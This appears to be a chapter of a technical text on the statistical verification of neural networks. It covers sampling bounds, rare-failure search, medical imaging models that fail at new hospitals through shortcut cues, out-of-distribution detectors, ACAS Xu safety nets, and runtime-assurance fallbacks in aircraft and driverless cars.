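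### Fitting a region to the samples

The *scenario approach* takes the smallest region of a given shape that contains every sampled output, then bounds how often a new output will fall outside it. The number of samples required depends on how many numbers describe the region. An interval is described by two, its lower and upper ends, and needs about 4,740 samples for 99.9% coverage at 95% confidence. A box in ten dimensions is described by 20 and needs about 27,900 samples for the same guarantee. The number of network inputs still doesn't matter, but a more flexible region needs more samples because it can fit the sampled outputs more closely.

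Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, consider both the scenario approach and a simpler alternative, the holdout method. We choose the region using one set of samples, then test it on a fresh set. Because the region is fixed before we draw the second set, the zero-failure bound applies, and 2,995 tests without a failure are enough for a region of any shape.

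*SAVER* (2024) presents a toolbox that can also enlarge a region until it contains the required share of outputs. Besides the scenario approach, it uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the distribution of scores in a sample can differ from the true one. In its usual form, the inequality needs

n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

samples to keep the difference below t everywhere. For t = 0.001 at 95% confidence, that is about 1.8 million samples. The advantage is that one sample then supports claims about every possible limit on the score, including limits chosen after seeing the results.

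*Scalable Quantitative Verification for Deep Neural Networks* describes a method that keeps testing until there is enough evidence to guarantee that a stated probabilistic property holds.

### Looking for rare failures

When failures are very rare, most random tests provide little information. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure by how much less likely it is in normal use.

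For example, suppose a sensor error follows the standard bell curve and the system fails when the error exceeds 5. A failure occurs about once in 3.5 million draws, so estimating the rate to within about 10% by ordinary sampling would take around 350 million draws. If we instead draw errors x from a bell curve centred on 5, about half of them cause failures, and we weight each failure by e^(12.5 − 5x). Fewer than 600 draws then give the same precision.

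But if the system also fails when the error is below −5, the shifted samples will almost certainly include none of those failures. The estimate will then be half the true rate, and the data will contain no sign of the mistake.

*Multilevel splitting* approaches the failures in stages. It needs a score that shows how close each input comes to causing a failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. The method works as follows:

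1. Draw 1,000 inputs and keep the 100 that come closest to failing.
2. Copy these and change the copies at random, accepting only changes that keep them at least as close to failure and follow the original distribution.
3. Repeat until many of the inputs fail, then multiply the shares kept at each stage.

If six stages each keep a tenth of the inputs, the estimated failure rate is one in a million. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* adapts the method to neural networks and handles larger networks than formal verification can. Any failure it finds is a real counterexample. If it finds none, the result is only an estimate, because the random changes may have missed a separate group of failures.

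*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely way a system can fail. In 2015, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. A search program controlled the random events in a flight simulator, such as the pilots' responses, and received rewards for near collisions and for choosing likely events. It learned which sequences of events to explore and found plausible encounters that ended in near collisions.

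Unlike Bak and Tran's backward search, a stress test can include manoeuvring aircraft and hesitant pilots, but a test that finds no failures may have missed one.

### What a random sample does not cover

Random sampling can miss changes that an attacker would choose deliberately. A network whose output depends only on the sum of its inputs is a hard case here, as it is for randomized smoothing. For a CamVid image, which has 2,073,600 input values, an attacker can shift the sum about 2,500 times as far as a typical random change. A random change would almost never shift it even 1% as far as the attacker can, so no practical number of samples would reveal the weakness.

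Hashemi and colleagues call one of their tests a "darkening adversary", but choose the amount of darkening at random. With 99.9% coverage, up to one in 1,000 random changes could still push the outputs outside the calculated region, and an attacker could search for those changes. VeriVITAL contrasts this with randomized smoothing, which covers the worst change within its radius but only for a noise-averaged version of the network.

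A guarantee also stops applying when the operating distribution changes. Suppose a network fails on every foggy image and no others, and 0.05% of test images are foggy. The network meets a failure limit of 0.1%. In a coastal city where 10% of images are foggy, it fails 10% of the time. Medical imaging models have failed in a similar way at new hospitals.

*Statistical Reachability Analysis of SCPSs Under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi et al., 2024) extends the statistical approach to changed distributions, but any such extension needs a limit on the size of the change. If no event's probability changes by more than 0.01, a failure rate of 0.001 can rise to at most 0.011, which is eleven times as high. The original test data cannot show how large the shift will be.

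### Why a small domain still helps

The zero-failure bound doesn't depend on input dimension, but a representative sample is easier to draw when the inputs are few and well understood. For a collision-avoidance network, engineers can record the five inputs in real traffic and check whether the test encounters have similar distances, angles and speeds, including important combinations of them. For photographs, they can compare weather and time of day, but not every feature of the images that might affect the network.

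A small domain also makes it easier to correct an unrepresentative sample. If fast intruders are four times as common in real traffic as in the tests, engineers can give the tests with fast intruders four times the weight. They don't have to discard the old data, but the corrected estimate is less precise because it relies heavily on fewer tests. This only works if the tests included enough fast intruders.

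With few inputs, engineers can combine sampling with proof. Suppose a verifier proves the property everywhere except in some undecided boxes, and these contain a share s of the inputs that occur in use. If n random tests inside the undecided boxes all pass, then at 95% confidence the overall failure rate is below about

3s / n.

If s is 1% and n is 3,000, the limit is 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the tests alone would give. The engineers need a reliable upper limit on s, which they can estimate by counting the recorded inputs that fall in the undecided boxes.

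### Choosing between proof and sampling

If the inputs are few and someone can write down the property, it makes sense to run a quick round of random tests to catch obvious failures, then try a proof. If occasional failures are acceptable, tests inside any boxes the verifier leaves undecided can bound the remaining risk.

Sampling alone is suitable when nobody can describe the input set mathematically but people can collect typical inputs and judge the outputs. A failure rate of something like 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 should also be acceptable, and the inputs should not come from an attacker. A supplier who reports such a result should state the source and number of the samples and the coverage and confidence they support.

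When an attacker can make small changes to ordinary inputs, one can sample inputs and prove local robustness around each. Blohm, Indri and colleagues develop this idea in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* and show that the number of samples does not depend on the input dimension. In the simplest case, if a verifier proves robustness around all 2,995 random inputs, then at 95% confidence it would succeed on at least 99.9% of new ones. The image classifiers Kaulen tested fall far short of this, since the verifier proved robustness for at most about two-thirds of the images.

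If the acceptable failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour and no proof is possible, neither method can justify relying on the network alone, so the remaining option is to change the system. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only when engineers design the system for it. They also recommend limiting each reliability calculation to a small number of interacting components.

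## Medical imaging models that fail at new hospitals

A typical network for adult chest X-rays reads an image reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 brightness values, each between 0 and 255. These limits are the same at every hospital, but the scanners, the patients, the proportion who are ill and the way people label the images all differ. A statistical guarantee holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test sample, so a network can pass thousands of tests at one hospital and do much worse at the next.

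### What the name leaves out

Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, describe six collections of chest X-rays that they class as adult:

| Dataset | Country | Mean age | Youngest patient | Beam from the front | Who or what assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | Vietnam | 54 | 2 years | 0% | Radiologists |
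| ChestX-ray14 | United States | 46 | 1 year | 40% | A program that reads reports |
| PadChest | Spain | 56 | Under 6 months | 17% | Radiologists and a program |
| CheXpert | United States | 60 | 18 years | 84% | A program that reads reports |
| MIMIC-CXR | United States | Not available | Not available | 58% | A program that reads reports |
| UKA-CXR | Germany | 66 | Under 6 months | 47% | Radiologists |

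At least four of the six "adult" collections include small children. The direction of the beam matters because when patients are too ill to stand, staff usually X-ray them from the front, which makes the heart look larger. The German images all come from intensive care units and were taken with 18 X-ray systems.

An engineer could include all of these conditions in an operational design domain (ODD), but developers often learn which ones matter only after a network has failed.

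### A network that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and tested each version on X-rays from patients who were not in its training data.

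They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
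| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled test images. Within each hospital, however, it was hardly better, or slightly worse, than the network trained only on that hospital's images. Most of its advantage came from comparing images across the two hospitals, where it could use the hospital each image came from as a clue.

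Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. If a share a of the pneumonia images and a share b of the others come from Mount Sinai, and we count ties as half, the rule has

AUC = ½ + (a − b)/2.

In the full collection, a is about 0.91 and b is about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images, which is higher than either single-hospital network scored on its own hospital's patients.

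The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

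Even a single hospital can contain several domains. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set was taken on the wards or in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so the scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

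### Why held-out patients do not reveal a shortcut

A *shortcut* is a cue that helps predict the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Developers usually keep some patients out of training and test the network on them. If those patients come from the same hospitals as the training data, the cue still predicts the label, so relying on it raises the test score. Testing on more patients from those hospitals would make the score more precise but would not remove this bias.

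Zech and colleagues demonstrated this by building five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In each group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the hospitals differed. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

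The evidence that the internal score became misleading is strong. It is less certain that the network got worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced group and 0.552 to 0.730 for the unbalanced one.

Models for detecting COVID-19 were a more extreme case. Many developers combined images of COVID-19 patients from one source with images of patients without the disease from another, so any feature that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease perfectly. Joseph Janizek explained in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School that a system can then learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

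In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced the usual method with 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH images. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Neither simpler networks nor a stricter definition of a positive image improved the results, so shortcuts are the most likely explanation.

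They also tested the shortcuts directly by swapping the left-right markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient and divided them by about 280 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

### Shortcuts that also work elsewhere

Testing a network at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that partly relies on sex will appear equally accurate at both.

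Zech and colleagues give an example that could arise at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. A network that relies on the tube to identify collapsed lungs may pass every external test but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis.

Better data collection removes some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that look for specific differences between positive and negative images. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This rules out only the cues the networks were looking for. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish COVID-19 images from one of those three collections,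 BIMCV, and their negatives from a separate Spanish collection. Networks trained on the two together still did poorly elsewhere.

### Tissue slides and foundation models

Pathology has the same problem, because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. In the Camelyon17 benchmark from *WILDS* (2020), a network must find tumours in small patches of lymph node tissue from hospitals outside its training data. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals, and the external test set has 85,054 patches from another. The benchmark's standard network classifies roughly 93% of patches correctly at the training hospitals and 70% at the new one.

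The 85,054 external patches come from only ten slides at one hospital, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The internal test patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, which makes the internal test unusually easy.

Developers now often start from a *foundation model*, a large network that is trained on a huge collection of images and can be adapted to many tasks. These models can still be sensitive to the hospital an image came from, despite their more varied training data. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them by checking whether the images that a model represents most similarly share a cancer type or a medical centre. In nine of the ten, the medical centre had more influence than the cancer type.

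Here, the hospital information encoded in the models caused mistakes, although a classifier does not always rely on such information. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the classification errors were not random and that they were explained by confusion between images from the same centre. It also cites Kömen and colleagues' comparison of 20 models, in which models with more training data tended to be more robust but none was fully robust. Performance still dropped between centres after correction of both the stain colours and the models' internal representations.

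Recent chest X-ray models show a similar pattern. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) measured how closely 18 medical foundation models agreed on each of 2,500 X-rays. The source dataset explained 48% of the variation in agreement, while the 14 medical findings explained 10%. After adjusting for age, sex and the other measured factors, the source still explained 13.8% and the findings 0.7%. These figures measure agreement between models rather than accuracy, so they can't be used to estimate how many patients the models would misdiagnose.

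### Whether the gap has narrowed

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms published between 2015 and 2021. Performance fell on external data for 70 (81%). The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms, and at least 0.10 for 21. No characteristic of the studies predicted the size of the drop.

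Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found an average drop of 6% across 77 studies, but the results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss, so a hospital can't rely on the average to predict its own result.

Newer results are mixed:

- Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, report a median AUC drop of about 0.03, but only six studies met their criteria.
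- In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, from 2025, the average AUC drop was 0.12.
- Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found drops of only 0.009 to 0.027 for chest X-rays, although all the hospitals in that comparison were in the United States.
- In *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a 2026 analysis of systems that detect macular degeneration in retinal photographs, studies with external validation reported slightly higher accuracy than those without. But these were different systems, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when one system moves.

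These studies cover different diseases and hospitals, so they do not establish a trend. Recent systems can still perform much worse at new hospitals, though some lose very little performance.

AUC can also hide a serious rise in false alarms. In one study that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, a network that detects neck fractures found 85% of them in its original test and 86% in an older group of patients, but its false alarm rate among patients without a fracture rose from 6% to 30%. The study was small, but an increase that large could make a system unusable even if it misses no more fractures.

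### What training and recalibration can repair

Training on data from several hospitals can help. In Indiana, Zech and colleagues' jointly trained network had the highest AUC of the three networks, although the uncertainty was large. Their results with engineered groups suggest that the hospitals in the training data should have similar disease rates. If the rates are very different, the network may learn to use the hospital as a clue to disease.

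Some methods train a network to ignore where an image came from. DeGrave and colleagues point out that these methods can't work when all the positive images come from one source and all the negative images from another, because removing the information that identifies the source would also remove the information that separates positive from negative images.

If only the disease rate differs, a hospital can correct the scores without retraining. Let π be the rate in the training data and π′ the local rate. The correction is

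new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

When pneumonia prevalence falls from Mount Sinai's 34.2% to the NIH's 1.2%, the formula changes a predicted probability of 50% to about 2.3%. It assumes that images of patients with pneumonia look alike at both hospitals, and that images of patients without it do too. That assumption is doubtful here, partly because Mount Sinai's positive labels included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Recalibration also leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it can't raise the AUC or stop the model from relying on a shortcut.

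Retraining on local images can help more. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), which describes a chest X-ray system for Thailand, reports that in the developers' earlier work, local adaptation closed much of the performance gap.

### Systems that worked in clinics

A trial in routine care tests the system on the patients who arrive, including those nobody thought to describe. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed a system for detecting diabetic eye disease at eleven clinics in Thailand. The system required images of a quality that the clinics could not always produce with their resources. Rejecting a poor image avoids an unreliable prediction, but the patient still needs to be screened.

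The technology was still useful despite that difficulty. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, in which the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a safeguard, and clinics could refer patients whose images were ungradable.

The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI software. In the group screened with the software, it marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, according to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without the software.

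*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results of a trial that enrolled 105,934 women. The trial counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due (or within two years of the last one). There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% and narrowly did so, but it did not show that the software reduces interval cancers.

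Screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and radiologists using the software had fewer images to read. These are good results for a narrow system, obtained without a mathematical description of a mammogram. They apply to radiologists using the software in Swedish screening, so a country with different equipment or patients would still need its own evidence.

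### What to record, and at how many hospitals

For each test image, developers should record at least:

- the hospital, department, scanner model and type of machine (portable or fixed)
- the direction of the beam and any later processing, such as compression or reversed colours
- the patient's age and sex, and whether they were already receiving treatment
- who or what assigned the label, and how they treated uncertain cases

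With these records, developers can calculate the disease rate and the error rate for each group and look for cues that predict the label. They should also report results for each finding separately. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, a protocol for a Brazilian trial, describes an external test in which one model detected every collapsed lung caused by air in the chest but only 55% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of the lung has lost its air.

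There is no accepted number of hospitals at which a domain counts as characterized, but the zero-failure bound gives a rough guide if we treat each hospital as one test. If a system works at all n randomly chosen hospitals, then at 95% confidence it fails at no more than

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

of hospitals like them. For three hospitals the limit is 63%, for ten it is 26%, and getting it below 10% takes 29. In practice, developers choose hospitals that are willing to share data, which makes even these limits optimistic. Each hospital must also supply enough patients with the disease. At Indiana's rate of 1%, finding 200 pneumonia cases would take about 20,000 images.

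A hospital can decide whether to buy a system without knowing how it performs everywhere. It can test the system on its own recent patients, set the threshold to suit them, and repeat the test when it changes a scanner or the supplier updates the software.

### What regulators require

Suleman and colleagues note that two sets of reporting guidelines, TRIPOD-AI and DECIDE-AI, call for external testing but are not legally binding. They screened 318 papers and excluded 211 at the first stage for lacking external validation.

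The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to support their claims with clinical evidence and to keep collecting data on safety and performance after a device is sold. In June 2025, Britain strengthened its own rules on monitoring devices after sale. A 2022 US law lets the Food and Drug Administration approve planned changes to a device in advance, so the manufacturer can make them without a new application. None of these laws sets a minimum number of hospitals for external validation.

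## Keeping a deployed system inside its verified domain

A hospital can retest a network whenever it replaces a scanner. But a car or an aircraft can leave its verified domain within seconds, so it needs an automatic check that detects this and triggers a safe response.

### Range checks on measured inputs

A system whose network has only a few measured inputs can check that it is inside the verified domain by comparing each input with the limits used in the proof. In a talk on certifying machine learning, Pagetti (2023) describes the operational design domain (ODD) of ACAS Xu as predefined ranges of inputs. Checking five inputs against their lower and upper limits takes ten comparisons, and the check rejects every input outside those limits and no others.

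Programmers can still write the input check incorrectly. A failed sensor calculation can produce the special value "not a number", and in standard floating-point arithmetic, testing whether that value is above or below a limit always gives "false". A program that rejects inputs below the lower limit or above the upper one would therefore accept it. The program should instead accept an input only if it is at least the lower limit and at most the upper one.

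A range check also can't detect a sensor that is stuck at a plausible value, or a condition that no input measures. For example, the inputs to the ACAS Xu networks describe only one intruder, so they can all be within range while a second intruder approaches.

A program can also check exactly whether a new CIFAR-10 photograph lies in the certified ball around any of 10,000 images. Comparing it with all of them takes about 31 million subtractions. But almost any new photograph would fail this check, because it differs from every certified image by far more than a few brightness levels. Engineers therefore use a looser check of whether the image resembles the training data. An image that passes may still lie outside every verified region.

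### How out-of-distribution detectors work

An out-of-distribution detector scores how closely an input resembles the training data and flags the input if the score is too low. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors that work with an already trained classifier.

The simplest detectors use the classifier's output. A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, an unfamiliar image can still get a high probability for one class. If a classifier with only the classes "cat", "truck" and "ship" gives a picture of a fox scores of 8, 2 and 1, the probability of "cat" is 99.7%.

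Other detectors use the classifier's features, the list of numbers h that it computes just before its final layer. They measure how far h is from the features of the training images. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance from a class average μ,

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where the matrix Σ describes how the features normally vary. A deviation of 5 counts as large in a direction where training images typically vary by 1, and as small where they vary by 10.

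A third group of detectors adjusts the network's internal values or weights before computing a score, for example by capping unusually large values. Hybrid detectors combine features with output scores.

### How many outside images they miss

Rozumnyi and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary ImageNet images, then measured what share of outside images it missed. With one accurate classifier and the best detector for each collection of outside images, the share missed on 11 older collections ranged from 1.2%, for a set of plant photographs, to 48.2%. It was 65.0% on their new collection, where no combination of model and detector they tried missed less than 51%.

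The new collection contains 655 images from ImageNet's validation set. Each has an ImageNet label but shows something outside the 1,000 classes. One image labelled "electric ray", for example, shows a Denison barb, a different kind of fish. These images are probably harder than most that a deployed system would receive, because ImageNet's human checkers had accepted them.

The results are also optimistic because an engineer has to choose a detector before knowing what the outside inputs will look like, and seven detectors came first on at least one of the 11 older collections.

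Some models can compare an image with words, so a detector can check whether a name outside the class list fits the image better than the names on it. How well this works depends heavily on which outside names the detector is given. With names that a language model had suggested as close relatives of each class, eight such models missed an average of 58.6% of the new collection. They missed 13.8% with the correct names of the 522 things in the images, but nobody has that list for a deployed system.

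### When detection can be learned

Fang and colleagues (2022) study this problem mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* Roughly, they call detection learnable if some method, trained only on in-distribution examples, approaches the best possible detector as the number of examples grows, whatever the out-of-distribution inputs turn out to be. They prove that in several settings no method can do this.

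One obstacle is that the same input can occur both inside and outside the domain. Suppose a car's operational design domain includes drizzle but not heavy rain, and some camera images look the same in both. Whether to raise an alarm for such an image depends on how often heavy rain produces it, and collecting more images in drizzle doesn't provide that information.

The theorems do not rule out useful detectors. Fang and colleagues also give necessary and sufficient conditions for detection to be learnable in some practical settings. In general, the more we know about what outside inputs can look like, the better the prospects for learning a detector. At the extreme, a range check requires no learning because the engineer already knows the exact boundary.

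### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if inputs rarely leave the domain. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is outside, and the detector catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm for 5% of inside inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the domain | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

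Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. If the detector missed 65% of outside inputs, as on the new ImageNet collection, 0.7% of its alarms would be correct.

A car that checked one image a second would get about 180 false alarms an hour at the 5% rate, so it could not stop for each one. Its designers could require several alarms in a row, but consecutive images are similar and tend to cause the same mistakes. Waiting also delays the response when the car really does leave the verified domain. False alarms matter less when the response causes little disruption, such as looking up the answer in a table.

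### Using the table where the network is wrong

The ACAS Xu networks imitate a lookup table, but they are least accurate when the table advises a turn, which is when accuracy matters most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with the table. The networks agreed with it in 92% to 99% of the states where it advises "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of the states where it advises a turn.

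*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey et al., 2021) proposes a *safety net*, which keeps the parts of the table where the network is unreliable. It divides the inputs into boxes with table entries at the corners. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it is one the table gives for that box. In 87% of boxes the table gives only one advisory, so the network must give the same one throughout. In flight, a simple program finds the current box and uses the network if the box has passed, or the stored part of the table if it has not.

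The test held both aircraft at fixed speeds with no vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. Bound propagation took about 15 minutes per network design, and complete verifiers needed another two to three days for the boxes it left undecided. Covering all five inputs would require about 36.8 billion boxes, and at the same rate the complete verifiers would need more than 600 years.

The published sizes of the safety net conflict. Damour and colleagues report about 4 kilobytes of failed boxes for each of their two chosen networks. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 170 boxes, or 0.06% of the total. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes from that study as 162 and 39 kilobytes, which would be about 2.2% and 0.5% of the boxes. For the original ACAS Xu design, Damour and colleagues report 974 kilobytes, which implies that about 13%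 of boxes failed.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the simplified research systems. They ran the networks on every grid point of the tables and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In use, the system rounds each input to the nearest grid point, so its advice always matches the table's at that point.

| System | Grid points | Handled by the networks | Networks | Stored corrections |
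|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

They compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS X tables need, but the simplified systems have far smaller tables, so the experiment shows that the method works but not that it saves memory. An array with one byte per grid point would give the same advice and take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, in each case less than the corresponding safety net. A more compact format would reduce the VerticalCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but the array could also shrink to about 17 MiB, because half a byte is enough to store one of nine advisories.

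Boniol and colleagues compress the table without a network by turning it into a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes/no questions that stores identical branches only once. For one table of about 90 million states, a diagram with 483,638 nodes reproduces it exactly. When a complete table of correct answers exists, exact compression may be a better choice than a network with a fallback. Both methods reproduce any mistakes in the table, so matching it perfectly does not prove that the aircraft stay apart.

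### Switching to a simpler controller

Most systems have no table of correct answers, but they can have a simpler backup controller. The European space standards body ECSS (2024) points out that an AI function is always part of a complete system, so other parts can limit what it does. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft first published in 2017, describes one such design, called *runtime assurance*. A monitor tracks the aircraft while a complex function, such as a neural network, controls it. If the aircraft gets too close to a safety limit, a switch transfers control to a recovery function that engineers have verified by conventional means.

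The safety argument doesn't depend on what the network does. Let R be a set of states from which the backup can always keep the aircraft safe and within R. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the network's command could take the aircraft out of R. If it could, the backup takes over. An aircraft that starts in R therefore never leaves it.

The argument requires several things of the backup and the monitor:

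- The backup must work from every state in R, including states outside the network's own domain.
- It must be able to keep the system safe until someone else takes over or the journey ends.
- It must not depend on the part that has failed. If fog blinds the camera, a backup that uses the same camera is no help.
- The monitor needs a reliable measurement of the current state and a model of motion that allows for the worst case.

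Switching is too late once the system has left R. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stopped lorry, its backup needs half a second to take over, and it then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 8) = 35 metres.

If the backup takes over 30 metres from the lorry, the car hits the lorry at about 9 metres per second, even though the backup does exactly what its designers proved it would do. On a wet road where the car can brake only half as hard, it needs 60 metres to stop. If the monitor also waits one second to rule out a false alarm, the car needs 80 metres.

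### Bringing a car to a safe stop

In SAE's J3016 standard, a car that cannot or should not continue its trip ends in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At automation level 3, the car can ask a person to take over, but at level 4 it has to reach this condition by itself.

Neither stopping nor pulling over is always safe. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The fallback manoeuvre was reasonable for the situation the software had inferred, but dangerous in the actual one.

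Some systems don't prevent drivers from using them outside their operational design domain (ODD). On 1 March 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot drove under a truck that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla contributed to the crash by failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla could have enforced that limit with a map showing which roads have cross traffic.

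Visibility is harder to check than road type. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

A fallback that relies on people can also be overloaded when many cars need help at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests caused delays, and some cars blocked traffic. The cars could handle each junction, but the number of simultaneous requests was far from normal.

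### The cost of a narrow domain

A narrower domain is easier to verify, but the system leaves it more often. If each departure carries some risk, the total risk per hour is

r + λc,

where r is the risk per hour inside the domain, λ is the number of departures per hour and c is the risk per departure.

Suppose a car that is allowed to drive in rain has 2 crashes per million hours inside its domain and leaves the domain once every 1,000 hours. Excluding rain halves the crash rate inside the domain, but the car now leaves it every 20 hours. If one departure in 20,000 ends in a crash, excluding rain raises the total from 2.05 to 3.5 crashes per million hours. With a better fallback that reduces this to one crash per million departures, excluding rain would instead lower the total from about 2 to 1.05.

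Designers can also reduce the number of departures. A taxi service can check the forecast and refuse a trip that would probably run into rain. A stricter limit for switching the network on than for switching it off prevents repeated handovers near the boundary. For example, a car might start automated driving only when it can see 300 metres ahead and stop when visibility falls below 200 metres.

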